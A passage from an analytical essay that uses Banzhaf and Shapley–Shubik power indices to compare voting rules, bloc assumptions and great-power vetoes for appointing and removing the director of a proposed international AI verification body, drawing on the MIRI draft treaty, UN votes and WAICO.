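Both numbers are correct for their own model. The large voter decides the result if between 113 and 187 of the small voters vote yes. If each of the 300 small voters tosses a coin, the number of yes votes is nearly always between 125 and 175, so the large voter is almost always decisive. In a random ordering, the large voter is equally likely to arrive at any point. It is pivotal if the small voters who joined before it hold between 30 and 50 percent of all votes. The small voters hold 80 percent in total, so the chance of this is about 20/80, or a quarter. In general, for a large voter with a share *w* of less than half, the Shapley–Shubik index approaches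 *w*/(1 − *w*) as the number of small voters grows.

The economist Dennis Leech tested power indices against evidence from British companies, where case studies and expert opinion indicate which large shareholders are really in control. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002) concluded that the Banzhaf index reflected differences in control much better. Petróczy cites Leech's work as the reason for applying the Banzhaf index to the International Monetary Fund, which has a few large members and many small ones.

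Leech also took up two of Coleman's objections in principle to the Shapley–Shubik index. The first is that the index treats a win as a quantity to be shared out, although the 1 that stands for winning in the mathematics is only a label. The second is that the index weights coalitions by their size. A state in the example council would add 1/15 to its index by joining all fourteen others and making that coalition win, but only 1/51,480 by doing the same for a particular coalition of seven. Leech could see no intuitive reason why size should matter so much.

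The shared-leaning model is one reason to use these weights. There are 3,432 coalitions of seven others and only one of fourteen, but the weights give each size the same total. That is appropriate if near-unanimous votes are as common as close ones. Petróczy and Csató chose the Shapley–Shubik index for the EU Council for roughly this reason, arguing that members' preferences there are similar, so support from some countries makes support from others more likely. Petróczy has therefore used a different index for each institution, which seems reasonable given how different the institutions are.

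Leech's evidence also has limited relevance here. As Leech acknowledged, the test covered companies in which good governance stops a large shareholder from taking private benefits. It therefore concerned influence and could not show which index does better when there are spoils to divide. And a council of fifteen governments has little in common with a company that has thousands of shareholders. The evidence would be more relevant to an AI body with close to two hundred members and votes weighted by computing power, where the United States might resemble the large shareholder.

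A further drawback of Shapley–Shubik is that an analyst who used it alone to compare quotas in such a body might conclude that the quota hardly mattered. Simulations reported in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) suggest that in large weighted bodies, the ratio between two voters' Shapley–Shubik indices is close to the ratio of their votes at any quota below 100 percent. For Banzhaf indices, this held only at a quota of half.

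### Counting in larger bodies

A computer can count the example council's coalitions by brute force. It runs through the numbers from 0 to 32,767 in binary and reads each digit as one state's vote. Each additional member doubles the number of coalitions. A board of 35 has about 34 billion, an executive council of 41 has 2.2 trillion, and a conference of 193 has more than 10⁵⁸. If each member has one vote, the binomial coefficients used above give exact answers at any size, but large bodies with weighted votes need a faster method than brute force.

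Generating functions count coalitions by their total votes without listing them. Give each voter with *w* votes a factor (1 + *xʷ*), where the 1 stands for a no and *xʷ* for a yes, and multiply the factors together. The coefficient of *xᵏ* is then the number of coalitions with exactly *k* votes. To find A's swings in the committee of three, leave A out and multiply the other two factors:

(1 + *x*⁴⁹)(1 + *x*) = 1 + *x* + *x*⁴⁹ + *x*⁵⁰

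A has a swing when the coalition's other members hold between 1 vote (the quota minus A's 50) and 50 votes (one below the quota). Three terms fall in that range, so A has three swings. The Shapley–Shubik index also depends on the size of each coalition, which a second variable can track.

*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) gives the fastest exact method of this kind. For *n* voters and a quota of *q* votes, the number of steps needed to compute all voters' Banzhaf measures grows in proportion to *n* + *q* log *q*, compared with *nq* for earlier methods. For Shapley–Shubik, it grows in proportion to *nq* log *q*, compared with *n*²*q*. Even the older Banzhaf method would take only about 129,000 basic steps for 193 members and a quota of 667 votes.

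The computation takes longer as the quota grows, so it can be slow when votes number in the millions. Dividing all the votes and the quota by a common factor doesn't change the results, but rounding can. If an analyst divided votes of 50, 49 and 1 by ten and rounded to whole numbers, A and B would have five votes each and C none. The quota of 51 would become 5.1, so A and C could no longer win together, and C would have no power.

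Binary decision diagrams are another exact method, and Petróczy used one for the International Monetary Fund's 191 members. The program takes the voters one at a time and branches on yes and no. It merges two branches when the remaining votes would affect the outcome in the same way on both, for example because both have seven votes so far. This keeps the diagram far smaller than the full list of coalitions.

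Random sampling works for almost any rule, including rules that no set of weights can express. The program draws random voting patterns, or random orderings of the states for Shapley–Shubik, and records how often each state is decisive. If the true value is 12.2 percent, a million draws give a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Blocking power is harder to estimate under rules with several vetoes, because only the few draws in which the proposal passes contribute to the estimate. *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* describes a way to combine exact methods with an approximation for bodies where a few members hold most of the votes.

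### Checks that catch errors

The winning coalitions alone are enough for a quick check of any swing count. Życzkowski and Słomczyński show that a voter's swings equal twice the number of winning coalitions that include it, minus the total number of winning coalitions. In the example council, each state belongs to 3,473 of the 4,944 winning coalitions, so it has 2 × 3,473 − 4,944 = 2,002 swings. As a second check, the harmonic mean of 40.5 and 7.2 percent should equal the raw measure of 12.2 percent, and it does. A voter with more votes should never have less power than one with fewer on any of these measures, and a state with a veto must have blocking power of exactly 100 percent.

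New code should also reproduce cases with known answers. The European Council of Ministers of 1958 has 14 winning coalitions, with ten swings each for the three large states, six each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and none for Luxembourg. Napel gives a five-voter game with 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and a quota of 51. The swings are 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3, and the Shapley–Shubik indices are 45 percent for the largest voter, 20 percent for the second largest and 11.7 percent for each of the other three.

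Published figures and formulas also need checking. Kakimura and Terai divide swings by 2ⁿ, whereas Napel divides by 2ⁿ⁻¹, so their Banzhaf values are half as large for the same game. Their Shapley–Shubik formula also has a misprint that starts one sum one vote too low. For the committee of three, the misprinted formula gives A the correct 2/3 but gives B and C 1/3 each. These values add up to 4/3, but Shapley–Shubik indices must add up to 1.

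## Deciding which states vote together

In a contest over the director, the United States and China would each expect some governments to vote with them, and an analyst has to decide which ones. The simplest way to model a bloc is to replace its members with one voter that holds all their votes.

With a US bloc of five, a Chinese bloc of four and six non-aligned states, the example council has eight voters and 2⁸ = 256 coalitions. At a quota of ten, 71 of these win. The two blocs win together if at least one non-aligned state joins them (63 coalitions). The US bloc wins without the Chinese bloc if five or six non-aligned states join it (7), and the Chinese bloc wins without the US bloc only if all six do (1). The US bloc has 69 swings, the Chinese bloc 57 and each non-aligned state 7, or 168 in total. The Chinese bloc's Banzhaf index is therefore 57/168, or 33.9 percent, and its Shapley–Shubik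 index is 26.8 percent. If China's three partners were non-aligned instead, China's Banzhaf index would be 6.7 percent and its Shapley–Shubik index 5.5 percent.

China's share varies by more than twenty points depending on which states are counted as its partners, but by at most about seven depending on which index is used. Both indices are calculated from which coalitions can win, and changing the blocs changes those coalitions. If one partner joined the non-aligned group, the Chinese bloc's blocking power would fall from 80 to 61 percent.

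### A procedure for setting the blocs

An analyst who tries several sets of blocs and keeps the most interesting one can get almost any result. It is safer to fix the method before computing anything:

1. Choose the evidence. Votes on AI institutions and on the heads of similar agencies are closest to the question, but there are few of them, so general voting records usually have to fill the gaps.
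2. For each council member, look at the votes in which the United States and China took opposite sides, and work out how often it sided with each. Votes in which the two agreed can't separate their supporters.
3. Set a cut-off for joining a bloc. A strict version might require a state to side with one power 90 percent of the time, and a loose version 70 percent. Everyone below the cut-off stays non-aligned.
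4. Compute the game with both versions, and also with a strict US bloc against a loose Chinese one and the reverse. Each side's power depends on the size of the other, so making both blocs smaller does not give a minimum for either.
5. Report the range, and name any state whose placement changes the conclusion.

No theory picks out 90 or 70 percent. The two versions show whether the choice matters.

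### General Assembly voting records

The UN General Assembly has the largest public record of how states vote. The simplest measure is an agreement score, the share of recorded votes in which two states voted the same way. This score depends heavily on the agenda. If the Assembly holds ten votes on a conflict where the United States stands nearly alone, many of its allies will appear to side with China ten times.

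In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten estimated an "ideal point" for each state in each year, which is its preferred position on a line that largely reflects attitudes to the US-led international order. Their model also places each resolution on that line. States well to one side of a resolution tend to vote yes, states well to the other side tend to vote no, and those in between tend to abstain. The General Assembly votes on some resolutions with the same wording year after year. By holding the positions of those resolutions fixed, the model can distinguish changes in a state's preferences from changes in the agenda.

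An analyst can then measure how far each council member's ideal point is from those of the United States and China, and put the member in a bloc only if it is much closer to one of them. This is better than a raw agreement score, but it still measures shared preferences, not whether a state would vote with its bloc against its own preferences. A state close to the United States will often back the same candidate because it wants the same kind of inspector. If Washington switched to a candidate that the state disliked, the state's ideal point would give no reason to expect it to follow, but an analyst who models the bloc as one voter assumes that it would.

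### Alliances and aid

Grouping states by alliance produces very lopsided blocs. The United States has defence treaties with most of Europe and with Japan, South Korea and Australia, among others, while China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. Using alliances alone would almost certainly underestimate China's support. It would probably also overestimate American support, because a government can rely on American troops and still prefer another candidate for director.

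Aid shows where a large state has leverage, but it is hard to interpret because a donor may be rewarding a government that already agrees with it or trying to win over one that does not. A recipient therefore belongs in the loose version of the donor's bloc, but belongs in the strict version only if its votes also match the donor's.

### The February 2026 vote on the UN's AI panel

The United States had little support in the most direct recent test of how states align on AI. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the forty members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no.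 American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, AP reported.

Taken literally, the vote implies a US bloc of one, or two if Paraguay has a seat. If the United States has no partners in the example council, the Chinese bloc keeps its four votes and the other ten states are non-aligned, a candidate can win with the Chinese bloc and at least six of the other eleven states (1,024 coalitions), or without the bloc and with at least ten of those states (12 coalitions). The United States has a swing in 262 of these 1,036 winning coalitions, so its blocking power is 25 percent, compared with 97 percent when it leads a bloc of five. The Chinese bloc's blocking power rises from 80 to 98 percent, although it gains no partners.

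The vote is not a useful measure of the Chinese bloc's size, because the group that includes China also includes Russia and most of NATO, and Beijing could not direct that group to vote for a particular candidate. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members are not in the count, and some may have stayed away to avoid choosing.

The US bloc would probably be larger in a vote on a director than it was in the Assembly vote. The Assembly was deciding whether to staff a UN panel that the United States did not want, and US allies risked little by supporting it. The United States would already have accepted a verification body, and its allies would be choosing who sends inspectors into data centres. The Assembly vote is good evidence that an alliance doesn't guarantee support on AI, but weaker evidence of what allies would do when a director's treatment of American companies was at stake. It therefore justifies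 including a strict version in which the United States votes alone, but not making that the main case.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has more visible support in the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more soon followed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 of these 37 signatories in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. By 9 November the total had reached 38, and China's legislature had decided to ratify the agreement, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026).

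If a fifteen-seat council reflected UN membership proportionally, these 38 states, including China, would hold about three seats. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in June favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. That grouping would also hold about three seats. The example council's blocs of five and four are somewhat larger than these proportional shares. Reserving seats for states with advanced AI could change these shares, because most members of the Chinese-led organisation have limited technical capacity.

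Signing the Shanghai agreement is a poor guide to whether a state will side with China, though. Kazakhstan signed it and also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Georgia signed five months after joining a European Union statement that welcomed the UN panel. Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) argues that the organisation attracts members by offering them AI capabilities, but that it may also give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". A state could join for the capabilities and still support China at the UN. A loose count could reasonably treat every signatory on the council as a Chinese partner, while a strict count would include only those that also side with China in General Assembly votes.

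It is unclear how the organisation will choose its own director. Magliveras (2026), a law professor, describes an agreement that creates a Council of all members, with an elected chair, and a Secretariat, but mentions no rule for choosing the Secretariat's head. According to SESEC, the organisation is still settling its leadership. If the Council treats the appointment as an ordinary decision, it will first seek consensus. If that fails, the appointment will need the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members.

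Magliveras calculates that with 29 members, 13 votes could carry a decision. But the quorum would be 20, and two-thirds of 20 rounds up to 14, so 13 votes would be enough only if somebody abstained. Timing may matter more than the quota, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. If the Council chose its first head at that point under the ordinary rule, China and one other member could outvote the third.

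### One voter, a union or a loose following

Treating a bloc as one voter makes sense when its members have agreed to always vote together. This measures the bloc's power, which is also China's power if Beijing decides how all four states vote.

The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed another method in 1977 for voters grouped in unions. It adapts the Shapley–Shubik index by counting only orderings in which the members of each union arrive one after another. Each union gets the same total as a single bloc would, and a member's index is the share of those orderings in which that member is pivotal. In the example council, the Chinese side's 26.8 percent comes to 6.7 percent for each of its four states, almost exactly what each would have if all fifteen states voted separately. The five states on the US side get 8.2 percent each, and the non-aligned states 5.4 percent. On this measure, forming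 unions increases the US side's power and leaves the Chinese side's almost unchanged.

Owen's unions suit partners that negotiate together but still cast their own votes. Splitting a bloc's power equally among its members would be wrong if the bloc takes an internal vote and then casts all its votes for the winner. Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, show this with Owen's figures for American presidential elections, where each state is a bloc of citizens. Dividing a state's Shapley–Shubik index by its population gives an Alaskan four times as much power as a Californian. When Owen calculated the citizens' indices properly, the Californian had twice as much power as the Alaskan.

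Partial loyalty falls between voting as a solid bloc and voting separately. Suppose each of China's three partners has an 80 percent chance of copying China's vote and otherwise tosses a coin. Half the coin tosses match China's vote, so each partner agrees with China 90 percent of the time. All three copy China in 51.2 percent of votes, two do in 38.4 percent, one in 9.6 percent and none in 0.8 percent. An analyst can count the coalitions for each case and average the results, using these percentages as weights. If the US bloc stays solid, a candidate passes 28.6 percent of the time. In 19.5 percent of all votes, the candidate passes but would have failed if China and the partners copying it had voted no. China's blocking power is therefore 19.5/28.6, or 68 percent, compared with 80 percent when its partners are fully loyal.

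The example also shows how to estimate loyalty from voting records. A partner that agrees with China in a share *a* of votes copies China's vote with probability 2*a* − 1, if its other votes behave like coin tosses. In the General Assembly they don't, because most members vote the same way on many resolutions. The formula will therefore tend to overstate loyalty unless the analyst uses only the votes in which the United States and China disagreed.

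### Why partners join and why they might leave

A bloc has more influence than a small state would have alone, but a state that joins has to share control over how the bloc votes. Leech and Leech measured this trade-off in a hypothetical legislature of 100 members with a quota of 51, where each bloc decides its position by simple majority. A bloc member's power is its chance of deciding the bloc's internal vote multiplied by the bloc's chance of deciding the final result.

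With one bloc, a member's power peaks when the bloc has 13 members. Each member then has about a 23 percent chance of deciding the internal vote, and the bloc has about an 83 percent chance of deciding the result, so each member's overall chance of deciding the result is 18.8 percent. In a legislature without blocs, that chance is about 8 percent for every member. As the bloc grows further, each new member adds less to its strength and reduces each member's control over it. Members outside the bloc have far less power, and almost none once the bloc has more than about twenty members.

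A rival bloc changes these incentives. Against a bloc of 20, the best size for the other bloc rises from 13 to 31, and at that size a member's power is only 13.6 percent. Once the other bloc has more than 26 members, those in the bloc of 20 have less power than independents and would gain by leaving or changing sides. If both blocs are large and about equal, they largely cancel each other out, and independents can have more power than members of either. Two blocs of 33 are balanced, but if one gets ahead, the incentives favour its further growth and the other's decline.

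By the same calculation, a partner's voting power in the example council depends heavily on who makes the bloc's decisions. If the Chinese side's four states settled their position by majority vote, a partner would have a 3/8 chance of deciding that position. The bloc decides the result in 57/128 of cases, so the partner's power would be 16.7 percent. It would do better to stay than to leave and vote alone, which would give it 8.6 percent. But if Beijing told its partners how to vote, a partner would have no voting power inside the bloc and 8.6 percent outside it.

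The second case seems closer to how a great power would lead smaller states. Partners would then need another reason to stay, such as access to Chinese models or loans, and an analyst should be less confident that a partner will stay if it gets little in return. Leech and Leech count only voting power as an incentive and do not consider whether a bloc would accept a newcomer.

### Votes on a person

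A state's general alignment may not predict how it votes on a director. A government that votes with Washington on most resolutions might still prefer a director from its own region, owe a favour to a candidate's country or object to something in a candidate's past.

Ukraine joined the European Union's statement welcoming the panel, but in the February vote it abstained on the appointments because of one of the forty names, the Russian expert Andrei Neznamov. UNRIC reports that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. An analyst who predicted Ukraine's vote from its general support for the panel would have been wrong.

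Earlier votes on the heads of agencies would be better evidence, but states often cast these in secret. On the same day as the Assembly's vote, a committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization chose between two candidates for director general by secret ballot, according to WIPO's *Election of the Director General in 2026* (2026). Such a ballot can show how much support a candidate had, but not which states gave it.

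The objection is a good reason not to rely on one set of blocs. Before any candidate is named, an analyst can do little more than run the strict and loose versions. Once candidates are named, it makes sense to add a run in which each candidate's home state and close neighbours support that candidate, whatever their usual bloc. General alignment is probably a better guide to votes on removal than to votes on appointment, because a vote to dismiss a director over an inspection report would be partly about the dispute between Beijing and Washington, and the director's nationality would matter less.

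## Consensus rules and great-power vetoes

Under a consensus rule, it hardly matters which states belong to which bloc, because any single state can stop a candidate. In the example council, only one of the 32,768 coalitions wins, the one containing all fifteen states. Each state has a swing in that coalition, so its blocking power is 1/1, or 100 percent. Because there are fifteen swings in total, each state's Banzhaf index is 1/15, or 6.7 percent. Each state's capture power is 1/32,767, or 0.003 percent.

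The two-thirds rule also gives every state an index of 6.7 percent, but a blocking power of only 40.5 percent. The Shapley–Shubik index is likewise the same under both rules. Index shares therefore do not show that every state has a veto under consensus and none has one under the two-thirds rule, because a veto held by every state gives none of them an advantage over the others.

In diplomacy, consensus usually means that nobody formally objects, so a silent state counts as a yes. Many governments will stay silent rather than be the only one to object. If all fifteen states share a leaning, as in Straffin's second model, the chance of consensus rises to one in sixteen. This helps explain how the OPCW's council can usually work by consensus, but that council can also fall back on a two-thirds vote, which a pure consensus rule does not allow.

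### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Article III establishes an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which oversees a Coalition Technical Body that coordinates verification. The council appoints and can recall the technical body's Director-General, who serves a four-year term, renewable once. All "proactive" council decisions require consensus. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that the two countries may remain the only members.

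Two voters can form four coalitions: neither state, the United States alone, China alone, or both. Only the coalition of both wins. Each state has one swing, so each has half the power on the Banzhaf index. Each also has half the power on the Shapley–Shubik index, because whichever state joins second is pivotal. Blocking power is 100 percent for both. Capture power is 33 percent, because China can turn only one of the three losing coalitions, the United States alone, into a winning one.

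In the council of two, one coalition in four wins, compared with 15.1 percent in the example council under a two-thirds rule. The council of two therefore looks more likely to appoint somebody, but only because the calculation treats the two governments' votes as independent coin tosses. If each government supported half of all candidates but the two voted the same way on only one candidate in five, the council of two would approve 10 percent of candidates. The example council would approve 14 percent, assuming its other thirteen members' votes were still independent coin tosses. If Washington and Beijing always disagreed, the council of two would never appoint anyone, but the example council could still appoint a candidate who won at least nine of the other thirteen votes. That happens in 1,093 of 8,192 cases, or 13 percent.

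The consensus rule works differently in each of the three votes on the director:

- **Appointment.** Either government can reject every candidate. Article III doesn't provide for a vacancy, so the post would stay empty unless the two agreed on a caretaker.
- **Renewal.** The draft doesn't specify who renews the term. If the council does so by consensus, either government can end a director's tenure after four years.
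- **Recall.** If recall counts as a proactive decision, which seems the natural reading, it needs both governments, and either can keep the director in office until the term ends.

Article III does not define "proactive," and the recall clause gives no voting rule. If either government could recall the director alone, three of the four coalitions would win. Each state's power to block a recall would fall to 33 percent, and its power to initiate a recall would rise to 100 percent. The director would then need the continuing support of both governments. The drafters of a real treaty should state the recall rule separately.

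The draft also reduces what a state would gain by capturing the director. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the council adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. These are short-notice visits that a state can request when it suspects another of a violation. Read literally, the consensus rule would let China block a challenge inspection of a Chinese data centre whoever the director was. The director does have one important power to act before the council does. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director can immediately change the limits on the computing power used to train AI, the size of chip clusters that the treaty covers, or the boundaries of restricted research. After thirty days, these changes need the council's approval.

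Scher and colleagues argue for this design partly because the United States and China lead AI development and no agreement would be viable without both. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They want the council's membership to reflect the two countries' position, and they argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to changes. They also expect each government to keep using its own intelligence services to verify the other's compliance, which should give both some assurance while they surrender as little autonomy as possible. Other powerful states might join the council, but the draft leaves that to negotiation.

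These reasons support giving both governments a large say, but they don't settle whether the two must agree on the director. If each government relies mainly on its own intelligence, it might be able to tolerate a director it dislikes. Its veto over the technical body's decisions would already protect it from most of what that director could do.

### The earlier draft without vetoes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a very different appointment rule. It proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the full conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. Appointing or recalling a Director-General takes a two-thirds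 majority.

If two-thirds means two-thirds of all members, the quota is ten, and each state voting alone has 40.5 percent blocking power and 7.2 percent capture power, as in the example council. Blocking takes six votes, so the five permanent members could all oppose a candidate and still lose to the ten elected members. Those ten could also dismiss a director whom both Washington and Beijing wanted to keep.

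The clause doesn't specify what the two-thirds is a share of. The quorum is ten, so if the rule means two-thirds of votes cast, seven members could appoint a director at a meeting of ten. The United States and China would each have good reason to ask for a clearer text before signing.

Under the earlier of the two drafts, the United States and China can lose a vote on the director even when they vote together. Under the later draft, they are the only governments with a vote.

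### Ten votes, including both great powers

A rule between these extremes would keep the fifteen seats and the quota of ten but require both great powers to be among the ten. A winning coalition then contains the United States, China and at least eight of the other thirteen states. There are 1,287 ways to choose eight of them, 715 to choose nine, 286 to choose ten, 78 to choose eleven, 13 to choose twelve and one to choose all thirteen, for a total of 2,380 winning coalitions, or 7.3 percent of all possible coalitions.

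Each great power has a swing in all 2,380 winning coalitions. Each of the 13 other states has a swing only when both great powers and exactly seven of the remaining twelve states vote yes, which happens in 792 coalitions. The total is 2 × 2,380 + 13 × 792 = 15,056 swings. The Banzhaf index is therefore 2,380/15,056, or 15.8 percent, for each great power and 792/15,056, or 5.3 percent, for each other state.

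The Shapley–Shubik index can be calculated from the positions of the two great powers in the ordering. They can occupy 105 possible pairs of positions. In 36 of these, both are among the first nine states to join, so the tenth state, one of the other thirteen, is pivotal. In the remaining 69, the second great power to join is pivotal. The great powers share 69/105 of the voting power equally, or 32.9 percent each, and the other thirteen states share 36/105, or 2.6 percent each.

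The indices differ because Shapley–Shubik gives more weight to large coalitions than Banzhaf does. An ordinary state has a swing only in coalitions of exactly ten, while a great power also has one in every larger winning coalition. Coalitions of ten account for 54 percent of a great power's Banzhaf swings, but only 4.3 of its 32.9 percentage points on Shapley–Shubik. The coalition of all fifteen accounts for only one of its 2,380 Banzhaf swings, but 6.7 of its Shapley–Shubik points.

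| Rule | Coalitions that win | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index | Blocking power | Capture power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of fifteen | 0.003% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 100% | 0.003% |
| Ten of fifteen | 15.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 40.5% | 7.2% |
| Ten of fifteen, including both great powers | 7.3% | 15.8% | 32.9% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Council of two, by consensus | 25% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 33.3% |

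The table gives the figures for the United States or China, with every state voting separately. Three of the rules give each of them a full veto, but the Banzhaf index under those rules ranges from 6.7 to 50 percent. Adding the joint veto to the two-thirds rule greatly increases their blocking power but barely changes their capture power. The other states' capture power falls from 7.2 to 2.6 percent and their blocking power from 40.5 to 33 percent.

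An analyst can model this rule in ordinary weighted-voting software by giving each great power six votes and every other state one, and setting the quota at 20.

### The Security Council on both indices

The UN Security Council has five vetoes, and the gap between the indices is much wider there. Brooks, Šarčević and Volić (2022), in *Weighted Simple Games and the Topology of Simplicial Complexes*, give a Banzhaf index of 16.7 percent for each permanent member and about 1.65 percent for each of the ten others. A direct count gives the same figures, since each permanent member has a swing in all 848 winning coalitions and each other member has a swing in 84 of them.

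On the Shapley–Shubik index, a permanent member has 19.6 percent of the voting power and a non-permanent member 0.19 percent. A non-permanent member is rarely pivotal in a random ordering because it must come ninth, after all five permanent members. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, puts the ratio between the two kinds of member at about 100 to 1 on Shapley–Shubik and 10 to 1 on Banzhaf. The ratio is 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan–Packel index, which counts only coalitions in which every member is needed to win. Abe warns that critics of a voting rule can choose the index that makes power look most concentrated, and its supporters the one that makes it look least concentrated. Negotiators of an AI body could do the same. In the example council with a joint veto, a Chinese negotiator could describe a great power as having three times an ordinary member's power,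 while a non-aligned one could put it at more than twelve times.

The enlargement of the Security Council in 1965 lowered each permanent member's share of voting power on the Banzhaf index from 18.1 to 16.7 percent. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) concludes from this that the permanent members lost power, but each kept its veto, and their blocking power remained 100 percent.

Vetoes also mean that a state can lose its voting power by quarrelling with a great power. Brooks and colleagues recalculated the index for a Security Council in which one non-permanent member never votes with one permanent member. Every winning coalition must include the permanent member, so the non-permanent member's power drops to zero. If two states with vetoes, such as the United States and China in an AI body, never voted together, nothing could pass.

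### Whether the vetoes are worth their cost

The main argument for vetoes is that the United States and China would not join without them. A body that could not inspect either country would miss most of the world's AI computing power, so it might be better to accept a rule that often blocks appointments than to lose one of the two countries. A director whom both had accepted would also be harder to dismiss as biased. If that director reported a breach at a Chinese site, Beijing would have to explain why it had agreed to the appointment.

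The existing inspectorates are evidence against this argument, because the United States and China belong to both the IAEA and the OPCW, and neither country has a formal veto over the director of either body. The OPCW is the better comparison, because the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member, while the IAEA's inspections are much less demanding for states with nuclear weapons. Still, governments may expect AI inspections to expose more valuable secrets, so these precedents don't establish that great powers would join an AI verification body without a veto.

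A formal veto also matters less to a state with reliable partners. When the two sides of the example council vote as blocs, 71 of 256 coalitions win at a quota of ten. Giving both great powers a veto removes only eight of these, and raises blocking power from 80 to 100 percent for China and from 97 to 100 percent for the United States. But if the United States has no partners, the veto raises its blocking power from 25 to 100 percent, and the number of winning coalitions falls from 1,036 to 638 out of 4,096. The veto therefore helps a great power most when it also does most to prevent an appointment.

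Seven candidates for UN Secretary-General were on the first straw poll on 30 July, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). AsiaOne's *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported that on 16 October none of the seven had the support of all five permanent members. If each permanent member had decided on each candidate by tossing a coin, the chance of this outcome would have been 80 percent, compared with 13 percent if only two members had vetoes. An AI body with two vetoes should therefore deadlock less often, unless the two governments usually want opposite things.

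The UN deadlock also attracted new candidates. Lana Nusseibeh, an Emirati diplomat who was not among the original seven, tied for second place with eight favourable votes in the 30 November poll, according to leaked results reported in People's Daily's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). On 5 December, Guterres called the Council "paralysed" and blamed divisions between the great powers for its failure to choose his successor, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026).

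A weak compromise candidate produced by the vetoes would be harder to detect than a vacancy. Washington and Beijing might each reject anyone with a record of confronting large states, and agree on somebody whom neither expected to cause trouble. Despite their many disagreements, they might both prefer an undemanding director, because a verification body would have the most to inspect in their two countries.

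A joint veto over appointments seems defensible if the alternative is a body without one of the great powers, provided that a deputy can run inspections while the post is empty. A veto over removal is harder to justify, because either government could use it to protect a director who favoured it. Drafters who want vetoes only for the first appointment would need to write an expiry date into the treaty, because a state with a veto can block amendments that would remove it. Changing the Security Council's voting rule requires ratification by all five permanent members, as Abe notes, and amendments to the MIRI draft need consensus in the Executive Council.

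## Two-thirds and simple majorities with one vote per state

When each state has one vote and none has a formal veto, a government can block a candidate only if enough others also oppose the candidate. With *n* votes and a quota of *q*, blocking takes *n* − *q* + 1 votes, which leaves the supporters with at most *q* − 1. Under a two-thirds rule, the quota is 10 in the example council and 129 in a full assembly of 193, so blocking takes 6 and 65 votes respectively. A bloc with that many seats can veto a candidate even if the treaty has no veto clause.

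For a full assembly, this blocking number is more useful than Coleman's measures. *International Organisation Analysed with the Power Index Method* (Lane 2005) gives each member of the International Labour Organization a blocking power of 34 percent, and a direct calculation for 193 states gives 35 percent. This would mean that one ordinary member could defeat a third of all successful proposals, which is hard to believe. The figure is so high because Coleman's measure treats each vote as a coin toss. If 193 states voted that way, fewer than two proposals in a million would reach two-thirds, and about half of those would have no votes to spare. Real assemblies often pass proposals by very wide margins, as the General Assembly did with its AI panel.

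### Counting the Chinese bloc's swings

Coleman's measures are more informative in a council of fifteen, especially once states form blocs. In the earlier example, the US bloc has five states, the Chinese bloc has four, and the six non-aligned states vote separately.

At a quota of ten, the Chinese bloc has a swing whenever the other states voting yes have six to nine votes in total, because its four votes then decide the result.

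- If the US bloc votes yes, it provides five of these votes, so one, two, three or four non-aligned states must also vote yes. There are 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56 ways for this to happen.
- If the US bloc votes no, all six non-aligned states must vote yes, which can happen in one way.

The Chinese bloc therefore has 57 swings. Of the 256 possible coalitions, 71 win and 185 lose, so the Chinese bloc's blocking power is 57/71, or 80 percent, and its capture power is 57/185, or 31 percent. The US bloc decides the result when the others have between five and nine votes, so it has 69 swings, a blocking power of 97 percent and a capture power of 37 percent.

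The same count at other quotas gives:

| Quota | Winning coalitions | Blocking power, US bloc | Blocking power, Chinese bloc | Capture power, US bloc | Capture power, Chinese bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 128 | 66% | 34% | 66% | 34% |
| 9 | 93 | 85% | 53% | 48% | 30% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 71 | 97% | 80% | 37% | 31% |
| 11 | 58 | 100% | 97% | 29% | 28% |
| 12 (three-quarters) | 42 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

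At a simple majority, blocking and capture power are equal because exactly half of the coalitions win. At three-quarters, four votes are enough to block, so both blocs have a veto. The fifth American seat then does not increase either measure.

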